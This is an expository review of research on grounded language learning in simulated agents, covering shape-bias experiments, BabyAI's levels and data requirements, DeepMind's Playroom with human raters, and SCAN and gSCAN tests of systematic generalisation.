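An agent could score well by memorising each instruction as a whole. To check for this, Hermann and colleagues trained their agent on about 90% of the pairs of colour and shape words and tested it on the rest. It followed the unseen phrases too, so it must have learned something about a colour word that did not depend on the shape word beside it.

This is a fairly easy test of systematic generalisation. With ten colours and forty shapes, for example, an agent trained on 360 of the 400 pairs would have seen each colour with about 36 different shapes. Withholding most of the pairs would make the test much harder.

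The wrong objects also affect how much a correct choice shows about what an agent has learned. Hermann and colleagues illustrate their set-up with the instruction "pick the pink striped ladder", where the alternatives are a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. An agent that ignores "striped" may choose the plain ladder, and one that ignores "ladder" may choose the chair. But an agent that ignores "pink" will always choose correctly, because only one of the four objects is a striped ladder. The test would need a striped ladder in another colour to detect this.

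"Larger" and "lighter" pose a different problem because they describe one object relative to another. The same ball can be the larger object in one episode and the smaller one in the next, so the agent has to compare. It learned to do so, and could apply both words to objects that were new to it. For "larger", though, it may have learned the shortcut of choosing the object that fills more of the picture, which works when both objects are equally far away. That shortcut would fail on a real street, where a cup in your hand fills more of your view than a car at the corner.

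The hardest task was to fetch an object from a particular one of two rooms. Hermann and colleagues trained agents to do this with a curriculum of four increasingly difficult lessons, each with a more complex layout or more objects and words. Only agents that had mastered one lesson succeeded at the next, and an agent that started in one room went on to master two. The curriculum helps because rewards are sparse. An untrained agent wandering through two rooms almost never reaches the right object, but an agent that has already learned to walk up to named objects will soon earn rewards by doing the same in two rooms.

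This is a small example of the growing virtual worlds that Kiela and colleagues had hoped for. But the agent's old skills were still useful after each change because every lesson took place in the same kind of world.

A curriculum can also help within a single room. Hill and colleagues taught the pencil agent 2 of the 40 shape words, then 5, then 10, then all 40. The agent moved on when its average reward reached 9.8 out of 10 over 1,000 episodes, which means it was choosing correctly about 99% of the time. It learned the 40 words sooner than an agent that started with all of them.

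### What the best five runs leave out

The learning curves for both agents average the best 5 of 16 runs. Each run had different randomly chosen settings, such as how far to adjust the network after each batch of experience. The curves would look the same whether the other 11 runs succeeded or learned nothing.

Suppose a method works with only 40% of the settings. The chance that at least 5 of 16 runs succeed is then about 83%, so a curve based on the best 5 runs would usually look perfect. But the method would still fail 60% of the time with a single untested choice of settings.

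Selecting the best five runs strengthens the evidence that reward alone taught the 59-word agent nothing, since even those runs failed. The comparisons between versions are also reasonably fair, because every version had the same advantage. But the curves can't show how dependably an agent learns words. Jaderberg and colleagues gave more information about dependability by plotting the final score of every run from best to worst. Each of their auxiliary tasks made good results less dependent on lucky settings. By 2023, Hafner and colleagues were using a single configuration of Dreamer for more than 150 tasks.

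### The growth of the vocabulary

The pencil agent learns its first words very slowly and then speeds up sharply. Young children often do the same, in what psychologists call the vocabulary spurt. Some of the agent's early delay occurs because it first has to learn to walk and to tell objects from walls.

Hill and colleagues tested whether knowing words also helps by comparing an agent that already knew 2 words with one that knew 20. Both could see and move, but the one with 20 words learned new ones faster. They take this as a sign that knowing words makes it easier to learn more. Another possible explanation is that an agent trained on 20 shapes has had more practice at telling shapes apart, which would help it even if the words themselves did not.

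The agent's spurt in word learning resembles children's, but this is weak evidence that they learn alike, because quite different ways of learning can evidently produce a similar pattern. Kim Plunkett and colleagues had already obtained such a spurt in 1992 from a simple network that learned from labelled examples and took no actions.

### The shape-bias experiment

Hill and colleagues also repeated a classic experiment first done with children. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) credits Barbara Landau and colleagues with discovering that two- and three-year-olds extend a new noun to things of the same shape, rather than the same size or texture. A child who learns that an object is "a dax" expects other daxes to have the same shape. This shape bias is one answer to the practical side of Quine's problem, because it rules out many possible meanings of a new word at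 once.

In the agent's version, "dax" always refers to a black pencil during training. The agent never encounters any other pencil or anything else black, so it can't tell whether "dax" means pencil, black, or black pencil. In the test, it hears "dax" and must choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. It has seen no blue things or forks in training. The agent doesn't learn from the test episodes, so testing doesn't influence the result.

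Choosing the same shape scores +10 and choosing the same colour scores −10, averaged over 1,000 test episodes. A score of −6, for example, means that the agent chose by shape 20% of the time. Hill and colleagues compared agents that had learned different sets of ordinary words alongside the ambiguous ones:

| Ordinary words in training | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| 8 colour words | Strong colour bias |
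| 8 shape words and 8 colour words | Colour bias |
| 20 shape words | Shape bias |

The first and last results are unsurprising, since each agent favoured the property that its other words referred to. In the balanced case, the other words referred to both properties equally, yet the agent still went by colour. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier for it to use. The network receives the picture as amounts of red, green and blue, but has to work out shapes by combining many pixels over several layers.

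A second experiment supports this explanation. Hill and colleagues modified the agent so that it could use any layer of its vision module when processing an instruction. It relied mainly on the early layers for colour words and more on the later ones for shape words. It relied much less on vision for "left" and "right" than for other words, and Hill and colleagues conclude that it grounds these two words more in its actions.

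Other researchers had found a shape bias in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hill and colleagues attribute that bias to the labels, most of which name things with a characteristic shape. However, *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that such networks, unlike people, rely more on texture than on shape. A network may well favour shape over colour but texture over shape, so "shape bias" means little unless one knows which feature shape was compared with.

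### Where children's shape bias comes from

The experiment suggests that children don't need an inborn preference for shape to develop a shape bias. A learner that starts out favouring colour can acquire the bias just from the words it learns, and young American children hear more words for shapes than for colours. In their first paper, Hill and colleagues concluded cautiously that the human bias could come as much from experience as from the child's perceptual system. In the 2020 version, they favour experience more firmly, though they report the same three training regimes.

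The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the only agent with a shape bias had learned more shape words than the others and no colour words. Its bias could therefore come from the number of shape words or from their share of the vocabulary. Children hear both kinds of word, so an agent with 20 shape words and 8 colour words would have been a closer comparison. That agent might or might not have shown a shape bias.

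The agent's initial preference for colour may also be weak evidence about children, because it seems to depend on how a computer stores pictures. Infants begin with blurred vision and poor sensitivity to contrast and colour. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) imitates the development of their vision by training networks on pictures that gradually improve in all three. The gradual change in contrast sensitivity alone produced a significant shape bias, with no change in the vocabulary. The shape bias could therefore come from words or eyesight, and no simulation can determine which of them matters in children.

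Studies of children provide more direct evidence. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes one in which researchers intensively taught 17-month-olds the names of new kinds of object, each with its own shape. The children developed a shape bias earlier than usual. Their vocabulary outside the laboratory also grew much faster than a control group's, which suggests that the bias in turn helps children learn words. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children’s Exploration of Solid Objects* adds that children whose early vocabularies lack the usual emphasis on shape don't show the bias.

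These studies are better evidence about children than the pencil agent's behaviour is. But researchers could not raise a child on colour words alone, or be sure that a child had never seen a fork, as they can with a simulated agent. The simulation shows that a general-purpose learner with no built-in rule about shape can acquire a shape bias from its vocabulary.

The test is also narrow. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* explains that in the version with children, the matching object has exactly the same simple shape as the original, so the child only has to know that shape is what counts. The agent's blue pencil matches just as exactly. Recognising that an armchair and a bar stool are both chairs takes more than knowing that shape counts.

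The pencil agent could not learn a name from one hearing. *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, by Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, describes a later agent that partly overcomes this limitation. It has an external memory for what it sees and hears. After a single introduction ("This is a dax"), it can follow the instruction "Put the dax on the bed". It first had to acquire this ability through slow training with ordinary reinforcement learning.

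Pretrained models can also pick up a new name from one example. Tür and colleagues showed five vision-language models, all small or from earlier generations, a picture of an object with an invented name, then an altered version of the picture, and asked whether the name still applied. Thirty people judged a selection of the same pairs. Both people and models were less willing to keep the name after a change of shape than after a change of texture, but the models still applied it to objects that people rejected. The models were also reluctant to use an invented name such as "blomwich" for an ordinary chair. Children similarly resist a second name for something they can already name, but the pencil agent starts with no words, so it has no earlier names to cause such resistance.

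## What does control over the world buy, and what does realism cost?

Hill and colleagues could run their shape-bias experiment because they decided everything the agent saw and heard. Researchers have this much control only in simple worlds, and they lose some of it as they make those worlds more realistic.

### A deliberately small problem

The argument for small worlds predates the agents that now learn in them. In *Miniature Language Acquisition*, Feldman, Lakoff and colleagues (1990) objected that researchers studied vision, language, inference and learning as if they were unrelated, and proposed a small task that requires all four.

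A computer receives pictures, each with a true sentence about it in some natural language. It then has to judge whether new sentences are true of new pictures. Each picture contains at most four circles, squares and triangles, light or dark, in three sizes. The English version has 22 words, enough for "a small dark circle is far above a square and a triangle". Its grammar, which the computer is not given, allows 36 descriptions of a single figure and so 36 + 36² = 1,332 phrases for one figure or two. There are nine ways to relate two phrases, such as "touches" and "far above", which makes about 16 million sentences (1,332 × 9 × 1,332). The computer may train on no more than half of the examples.

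Feldman and colleagues thought this a fair test because it leaves little room for shortcuts. The program has to do the whole job, so a linguist can't leave the vision part for someone else to solve later. The same program must also learn an equivalent part of any other language, so its designers can't just build in English. Mixtec, for example, has no prepositions and describes spatial relations in terms of body parts. If the designers build in too much, the program will fail on some languages, though with too little it will probably learn none.

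The designers must also be able to adapt their program within a day to any of a long list of small additions. Some of these are harder than they look. Adding "thing" means that a noun no longer has to name a shape. Adding "over" is harder still, because whether a circle is over a square can depend on whether a triangle seems to be holding it up, and dialects differ on this. The one-day rule guards well against programs that fit only one toy problem. But the learner in this task only judges sentences and never acts on them, and Feldman and colleagues did not offer it as a model of how people learn language.

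### BabyAI's language and levels

BabyAI adds action to a language of similar simplicity. Its grammar builds an instruction by replacing general terms with more specific ones until only words remain:

```
PART after you PART
put THING next to THING after you open DOOR
put ARTICLE COLOUR key next to ARTICLE COLOUR box after you open ARTICLE door
put a grey key next to the blue box after you open the door
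```

The same rules explain the figure of 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions. A description has one of two articles, one of six colours or none, and one of four locations ("behind you", for instance) or none. That gives 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions for each of the four kinds of object, or 280 in all, of which 210 are not doors. The rest is multiplication:

- Clauses: 280 with "go to", 210 with "pick up", 70 with "open" and 210 × 280 with "put", or 59,360 in total.
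- Parts: one clause, or two joined by "and", which makes 59,360 + 59,360² ≈ 3.52 × 10⁹.
- Instructions: one part, or two joined by "then" or "after you", which makes about 2 × (3.52 × 10⁹)² ≈ 2.48 × 10¹⁹.

About 96% of these instructions consist of four "put" clauses in a row. Their huge number therefore comes mostly from repetition, and the agent has to learn far fewer separate meanings than there are instructions.

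The agent has a small field of view and can't see through walls or closed doors, so in the larger levels, which have nine connected rooms, it has to explore and remember. The 19 levels combine 13 skills, such as ignoring irrelevant objects, unlocking doors and understanding location words. In the easiest level, the room contains a single object, so the agent needs no language. GoToRedBall adds other objects but always gives the same instruction, and *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that an agent can solve it by sight alone. GoToLocal is the first level where the agent needs the instruction, which can name any object in the room. The final level, BossLevel, requires all 13 skills, and the agent may have to work out for itself that a door is locked and that it needs the key of the same colour.

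Two programs take the place of people. The verifier checks whether the agent's actions fulfilled the instruction, and accepts any red door for "go to a red door". A scripted teacher demonstrates how to complete any mission, using a stack of subgoals. If it needs a box it has not yet seen, it puts "explore" on top of the stack, and exploring may in turn require opening a door or fetching a key. The teacher plans using only cells it has already seen, but it receives each instruction already broken into parts, so it does not have to parse the sentence.

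### How much teaching the agents needed

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues count a level as solved when the agent succeeds on at least 99% of missions. They estimated how many demonstrations an agent needs to reach that by imitation learning, and how many episodes by reinforcement learning:

| Level | Task | Demonstrations | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 8,400–12,400 | 15,900–17,400 |
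| GoToRedBall | Go to the red ball among objects of any colour | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| GoToLocal | Go to whichever object the instruction names | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1.1 million |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object, sometimes identified by location | 204,000–241,000 | 1.4–1.6 million |
| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2.2–2.7 million |
| GoTo | Go to a named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341,000–409,000 | 816,000–2 million |

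BossLevel remained unsolved. After a million demonstrations the agent succeeded on 77% of its missions.

The platform was meant as preparation for human teachers, and these numbers are far too high for that. At ten seconds per demonstration, a person would need about 420 hours to give the 150,000 demonstrations required to teach an agent to walk up to a named object in one room. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues thought that learning had to become at least a thousand times more efficient, which would reduce the 420 hours to 25 minutes or less.

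A curriculum helped when the first level was well chosen. An agent already trained on GoToLocal needed only 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations to learn PickupLoc, but training first on an empty maze raised the number needed for GoTo to between 444,000 and 602,000. These figures seem to leave out the demonstrations for the first level. With those included, GoToLocal and PickupLoc together take 220,000 to 282,000, no fewer than PickupLoc takes from scratch, so the curriculum saves demonstrations only if the agent has to learn both levels anyway.

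Interactive teaching was more clearly useful. The agent began with 1,024 demonstrations, and in each round the scripted teacher enlarged the collection by about a fifth, demonstrating missions the agent had just failed. With this method, GoToRedBallGrey required under 1,900 demonstrations, less than a quarter of the original requirement, and GoToLocal required about 100,000. Agents also learned faster by copying another trained agent than the script, perhaps because teacher and learner had the same kind of network, but this teacher has to be trained first.

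### Later results on BabyAI

Part of the inefficiency came from the design of the 2018 network. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) removed a step that merged information from neighbouring cells, and this alone reduced the episodes needed for GoToLocal from 1.3 million to 381,000. That threefold gain is large for such a small change, but far short of a thousandfold. With two further changes, the score on BossLevel rose from 77% to 90.4%, though performance on one other level fell slightly, and each score comes from a single training run. The improved agent still needed a great deal of data. It had reached 100% on one level with a million demonstrations, but *DAIL*, a 2025 paper on learning from ambiguous instructions, trained it on 100,000 demonstrations of that level and reports a score of about 87.9%.

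Most recent scores on BabyAI come from language models tested on a text version, in which a program describes the grid in words and the model outputs an action. Like SIMA 2, the model has already learned the language, and it can match words in the instruction to the same words in the description. Some versions also replace single steps with larger actions, as *PriorZero* (2026) does, so the scores aren't comparable with those from 2018.

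BabyAI scores from different papers aren't always comparable. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78% on the BabyAI tasks in *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests scoring low across the board*. The same model scored 86.7% in *AgentGym-RL* (2025), which uses a different selection of levels. The best result in that paper was 96.7%, from a small open model that had scored 66.7% before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 scored 94.4%. These percentages fit a test of 90 missions, which would mean the small model completed two more missions than o3.

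By 2026 the standard tasks were too easy for some models. In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini already did so well on four of BALROG's five BabyAI tasks that there was no room to measure improvement. On the fifth, which combines picking up one object with going to another, it succeeded about 67% of the time. Huang's group then let the model write and revise small reusable programs based on its own attempts, and after 200 episodes it succeeded nearly every time. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues had wanted this kind of efficiency, but the episodes taught the model routines for moving around a grid rather than the meanings of words.

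A model can know the words in an instruction and still fail to carry it out. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that Jev completed only 20.8% of 250 missions. It tried to move forward on 64% of its steps, but a wall or an object blocked nearly all of these moves. Since nothing had changed, Jev then received the same description and usually made the same choice. A fuller explanation of the rules raised its score to 25.6%, but most of these loops remained. Jev's trouble was probably with acting, since it completed half of the "go to" missions but only 2% of those that required putting one object next to another.

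### What control makes possible

Jev's loops are easy to diagnose because BabyAI is deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Researchers can also recreate any mission from its seed, the number from which the program generates the layout and the instruction. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the model attempted each of 20 seeds six times. Any difference in success between attempts at the same seed must come from randomness in the model, because the world was identical.

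Other laboratories can repeat whole experiments too. *Working Memory Graphs* (2019) reran the original BabyAI agent, which needed 1.06 million episodes for GoToLocal, close to the published estimate of about a million. Hui and colleagues got 1.3 million from the same design, with large differences between runs. Even when the world repeats exactly, a network that starts from different random numbers learns somewhat differently.

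Control also allows researchers to change one factor at a time. GoToRedBall and GoToLocal have the same room and the same kinds of clutter, and differ only in whether the instruction varies. Varying it roughly triples the number of demonstrations and episodes the agent needs, which is a fair estimate of how much more training the extra language requires. Separating factors can be hard even in a gridworld. *Multimodal Sequential Generative Models for Semi-Supervised Language Instruction Following* (2023) uses one-room versions of two nine-room levels to vary the size of the world while keeping the language the same. But a single room has no doors, so the change also removed the instructions to open doors.

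A third use of control is to withhold chosen combinations of words and things from training. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) did this with orange ducks in the Playroom, a 3D world of toys and furniture. They removed all 23,000 episodes in which an orange duck was present, whether or not anyone had mentioned it, and kept other orange things and other ducks. The agent could then lift an orange duck on request almost as well as an agent trained on all the episodes. The group could find every such episode because the game engine records what each room contains, whereas someone would have had to search photographs or video by eye.

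Finally, a program can score the agent, which makes very large experiments practical. The 2018 reinforcement learning results required millions of judgments about whether an agent had obeyed an instruction, none of which had to come from a person.

### The price of images and movement

Realistic visuals, controls and language each add their own burden to training, and experiments in BabyAI give an estimate for visuals. Hui and colleagues replaced the number codes for the cells with small pictures of them. Training slowed from about 900 frames a second to 540, and the agent failed to learn two of the six levels until they halved the learning rate, which determines how far the network adjusts after each batch of experience. With that change, the agent needed no more episodes on most levels than it had with number codes. Realistic images would add a far greater burden, because in BabyAI's pictures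 a red ball always looks the same, lighting and viewpoint never vary, and no object partly hides another.

Realistic movement makes tasks longer. The scripted teacher needs about 12 actions to put one object next to another in a single BabyAI room. In the Playroom, people took 28 seconds on average to carry out an instruction. The agent there moves with a simulated mouse and keyboard and chooses 15 actions a second, so it would take 420 actions in that time. Longer tasks make rewards rarer and imitation harder. If the agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, its total loss over T steps can grow as fast as εT², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the loss. This is because one early mistake can put the agent in a situation that no demonstrator ever faced, where it keeps making mistakes for the rest of the episode.

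A 2021 DeepMind agent makes fewer decisions because it looks at the world only 3.75 times a second and plans eight small movements after each look. An instruction that takes 28 seconds to carry out then requires about 105 decisions, but the agent reacts more slowly to anything unexpected.

The table compares four kinds of world.

| World | Speed | How success is decided | Source of the language |
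|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Over 3,000 frames a second on a laptop | A program checks the grid | A grammar |
| Stylised 3D room (Playroom) | 30 steps a second when people play; much faster when agents play alone | A program for six simple tasks, human raters for the rest | People, following short prompts |
| Scanned buildings (Room-to-Room) | Each step jumps about 2.25 metres between stored photographs | A program measures the distance from the goal | Crowd workers |
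| Commercial games (SIMA 2) | One graphics processor for every running copy | Software reads text on the screen, or five people judge a video | Mostly players |

Commercial games are the most expensive of the four. Running a thousand copies at once requires a thousand graphics processors. The games hide their internal state, so software can confirm a success only if the game shows it on screen. The SIMA Team needed people to judge all other tasks.

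Room-to-Room combines natural-language instructions with simple automatic scoring. This is possible because every instruction has the same kind of goal, a place to stop, which a program can check without interpreting the instruction. The score is therefore weaker evidence of language understanding, since an agent that ignores a landmark in the instruction, such as the moose antlers, still gets full marks if it happens to stop within three metres of the goal.

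### When people supply the language

DeepMind's Playroom was an attempt to study instructions with no such common goal. Researchers paired people in more than 600,000 short episodes. One person, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something in the room", sometimes with a hint to mention colours. The setter looked around, made up an instruction and typed it, and the other person, the solver, carried it out. The setters turned 24 basic prompts into 320,144 different instructions, with a vocabulary of about 550 words.

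The prompts were a compromise between full scripts and no direction at all. Without direction, people might have repeated a few favourite activities and skipped simple skills they took for granted. To write full scripts, the researchers would have had to think of everything in advance.

People's instructions are less precise than those generated by a grammar. One setter was looking at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was next to the same table. The group counted this as a success because the keyboard matched the instruction, although it was almost certainly not the object the setter meant. BabyAI can't have this mismatch between what was meant and what counts as success, because an instruction there means whatever the verifier accepts.

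The recordings also took a lot of people's time. Each episode needed two people and lasted 55 seconds on average, which adds up to nearly 19,000 person-hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one person. BabyAI's scripted teacher can produce a million demonstrations without anyone present. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team recorded almost three years of play in the larger, multi-room Playhouse, with 778,808 different instructions (*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, 2021).

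### How people judged success

The 2020 group first wrote programs to score six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. Even people did not get perfect scores, because they sometimes disagreed with the programmers about when a task was finished. To score a task like putting one object near another, for example, programmers have to decide how close counts as "near".

The group therefore asked people to watch recordings and judge them. An agent trained only to copy the recorded actions succeeded in 20% of episodes. The best agent, which was also rewarded when a second network could not tell its behaviour from a human's, succeeded in 57%. People succeeded in over 90%. An agent that received no language succeeded in fewer than 5%, so success depended largely on the instructions. The best agent succeeded 59% of the time in live sessions, where a person gave it instructions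 directly. Human judgement is also an imperfect measure. When several raters watched the same human solver, individual verdicts matched the majority about 88% of the time.

An agent's accuracy at predicting people's next actions was a poor substitute for these judgements. Agents trained with the extra rewards predicted recorded actions less accurately than those trained by copying alone, but did better at the tasks. A researcher who relied on prediction accuracy because it was easier to measure would have picked the agent that was worse at the tasks.

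The group also trained a network to imitate the raters. They scored it by averaging its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would give 50%. It reached 82% on episodes with human solvers but only 62% on the best agent's episodes. But its errors largely averaged out over many episodes, and its estimates of overall success rates closely followed the human ones across a wide range of agents. Such a network can help researchers choose between two designs, but it is not reliable enough for judging whether an agent obeyed a particular instruction.

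In 2021, the Playhouse agent satisfied cooperative people 75% of the time, still by imitation. To improve it further, the Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, needed rewards for instructions that no program could check. Raters watched recordings and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. They compared moments within one episode because two free-form episodes are usually too different to compare. The team collected 5.1 million of these marks and used them to train a network that estimates how well an episode is going, U. If a rater marked progress between an earlier and a later moment, training raised

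P(later is better) = σ(U_later − U_earlier)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The agent's reward at each step was the change in U. Suppose the instruction is to put a tissue roll in the bath. If picking up the roll raises U from 0.1 to 0.6, the agent earns 0.5, and if dropping it on the floor returns U to 0.1, the agent loses the 0.5 again. It can't collect points by picking up the roll over and over.

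The agent practised on recorded instructions, which costs far less than having people present but rules out real conversation. If the agent asked which roll the setter meant, it would get no answer.

After this training, the agent succeeded with people over 90% as often as human solvers did in similar conditions. It also roughly doubled its score on the scripted task of putting one object next to another, although it had never received a reward from the script. Another version, trained directly on the scripted rewards, did well on the scripted tasks but struggled when people gave the instructions.

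## Do agents generalise better when the simulated world is richer?

Realistic worlds slow training down and make success harder to score, but they may still be worth using if agents learn something in them that they can't learn in simple ones. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) argue that they do in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*. They gave agents of the same design similar tasks in a gridworld and in a 3D room. The agents in the 3D room were better at following new combinations of familiar words, an ability called systematic generalisation, which critics have long said neural networks lack.

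### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic case against neural networks as models of the mind in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", even if they have never heard it. This is easy to explain if thoughts, like sentences, are built from parts by rules, because the same parts and rule produce both. But a network that learns by association could easily learn the first sentence without the second. If minds were such networks, it would be a coincidence that people who understand one such sentence also understand the other.

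One reply is that a network may become systematic with the right experience, even though its design doesn't guarantee this. Another is that people aren't perfectly systematic either. Hill and colleagues accept both replies, so they ask under what conditions networks generalise well, not whether they can.

### SCAN and the word "jump"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the argument into a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into lists of action symbols. For example, "jump around right" becomes "turn right, jump" four times. SCAN has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. A network trained on a random 80% of these commands translated 99.8% of the rest correctly.

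Lake and Baroni then trained networks on every kind of command with "walk", "run" and "look", but on "jump" only as a command by itself. They tested the networks on longer commands such as "jump twice". The best of 180 network designs got 1.2% of them right.

The same experiment with "turn left" gave a score of 90%, because turning left is also part of "walk left" and many other commands, so the network had practised the action in many contexts. It had no such evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. After training on eight longer commands with "jump", a network got 38.3% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4%. A person would presumably need none of these extra examples. Even the successful networks had strange gaps. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

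SCAN has no simulated world, so it tests rules of combination without grounding. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) added pictures. Each picture contains five letters or digits, and the network answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether an A is to the left of a B. The researchers varied how many other characters each character was paired with in the training questions. When each had only one partner, two general-purpose networks called MAC and FiLM got 14% and 35% of questions about new pairs wrong, compared with about 50% for guessing. With all 35 possible partners, both had error rates under 1%. Every training set had a million examples, so the improvement came from the variety of pairs, not the amount of data.

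A third network, made of modules connected in a tree, solved even the hardest version. But the researchers had chosen the tree to match the structure of the questions, and that structure was much of what the other networks had to learn.

### Grounding the commands in a grid

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, a version of SCAN in which the commands refer to coloured shapes on a 6×6 grid. The right actions for "walk to the small red circle" therefore depend on what else is on the grid. The network receives the contents of the cells as codes, much as in BabyAI, and learns from more than 300,000 demonstrations.

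One test item is "walk to the red square". During training, red squares appear in the background but are never the target, although red circles and blue squares are. The first network succeeded on 23.5% of such items, compared with 97.7% when only the layout was new.

Later networks did much better on some of the tests. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and let information flow in both directions between the words and the grid. Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, had a model make up related commands for the same grid, work out the actions for each, and use these as examples when carrying out the real command.

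| What training left out | First network (2020) | Transformer (2021) | Transformer with its own examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the exact layout | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Red squares as targets | 24% | 99% | 98% |
| Calling a circle of a certain size "small" | 35% | 99% | 99% |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 23% | 22% | 80% |
| Targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% | 3% |
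| All but one example of "cautiously" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The red-square score rose from 24% to 99% without any change to the world, so the gridworld had not caused the original failure. Most of the remaining failures have little to do with grounding. When the 2021 agent had to pull something while spinning, it ended up in the right place 88% of the time but usually got the sequence of actions wrong. It also needed a lot of data for a language of 18 words. Its scores fell sharply on most tests when it trained on less than about 40% of the data, or 144,000 examples.

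Richer language did not help either. Spilsbury and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the commands, which raised the vocabulary from 18 words to 859. Their model's score on pulling while spinning then fell from 80% to 59%.

### The same agent in two worlds

Hill and colleagues built their agent much like the pencil agent. Their 3D room has simulated physics, and the agent chooses among 26 actions for moving, looking and handling objects. It first learned to find 43 objects and to lift 31 of them. It could then lift the other 12, mostly vehicles, almost every time. Lifting in this room hardly depends on an object's shape, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

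Putting things down is harder because the agent has to carry the object over a bed or tray without knocking it on anything. After practising with about 20 objects, the agent succeeded over 90% of the time at putting down ten others that it had only lifted before.

To compare this with a gridworld, the researchers had to simplify the task. They reduced the number of objects to ten, trained the agent to lift all ten and to put three of them on the bed, and then tested whether it could put the other seven on the bed. The table gives the share of successful test episodes for this and the group's other comparisons.

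| Task | Simpler condition | Richer condition | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting | 0.40 (gridworld from above) | 0.63 (3D room) | Graphics, viewpoint, movement and length of task |
| Putting | 0.40 (gridworld from above) | 0.60 (gridworld centred on the agent) | Viewpoint, and how much of the room is visible |
| New colour-shape phrases | 0.91 (gridworld) | 0.97 (3D room) | Graphics, viewpoint, movement and length of task |
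| New colour-shape phrases | 0.80 (still pictures) | 1.00 (moving agent) | Number of views, and method of learning |
| "Not" with new objects | 0.40 (6 training words) | 0.78 (100 training words) | Number of words and objects |

### Why the viewpoint matters

In the first gridworld, the agent sees the whole 9×9 room from above, including itself. A bed two squares to its right appears in a different part of the picture depending on which of the 81 squares the agent is on, and the network has to learn that all these pictures require the same action. In an egocentric view, the agent is always at the centre, so a bed two squares to the right always appears in the same place. This makes it easier for the agent to reuse what it learned while carrying one object to the bed when it has to carry another.

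Changing to this view raised the score from 0.40 to 0.60, close to the 3D room's 0.63. But the new view covered only 5×5 squares, so the agent also had to remember things it could no longer see. To test whether this memory demand affected the score, the researchers enlarged the view to show the whole room at all times, keeping the agent at the centre. The agent then scored 0.64, so it did as well in a fully visible flat grid of simple shapes as in a 3D room with physics.

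"Realism" is therefore too broad a term for the cause. An egocentric view is realistic because people also see the world from where they stand, but it doesn't require realistic graphics or movement. A gridworld can easily have one, and BabyAI already did.

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, found similar benefits in simple 2D games without language. They trained agents on five levels of a game based on *Zelda* and tested them on 45 new ones. With the usual view from above, the agents won 0.4% of the test games. When the view was centred on the agent, rotated to match the direction it faced and cropped to its immediate surroundings, they won 22%. Without cropping, they won only 0.9%, whereas in the bed task a restricted view made no difference. In a version of *Boulder Dash*, none of the changes raised the test score above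 1%. So an egocentric view often helps, but how much and why depend on the game.

### Still pictures and new phrases

Comparing still pictures with a moving agent tests another aspect of richness, the number of views. In one condition, a network looked at a single picture of two objects and answered "left" or "right" to a phrase such as "find a red ball". In the other, an agent with nearly the same network walked up to the object, so it saw both objects from many distances and angles. The gap between 0.80 and 1.00 is large and consistent across runs.

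But the agent also learned from rewards rather than correct answers, and it could move close to objects. The still-picture network reached only 95% even on its training phrases, perhaps because the objects were too far away to tell apart. A fairer test would train that network on pictures recorded during the agent's walks. If it then scored close to 1.00, the variety of views would be the cause, and acting would matter only as a way of collecting those views.

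The difference between worlds on colour-shape phrases, 0.91 against 0.97, was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The test was also unlikely to show a difference, because the agent trained on 96 of the 100 possible combinations of ten colours and ten shapes. In the 3D room, the four new combinations were red and green hats and red and green ice lollies. Agents had already passed similar tests in 2017, and the Playroom agent later passed one with orange ducks.

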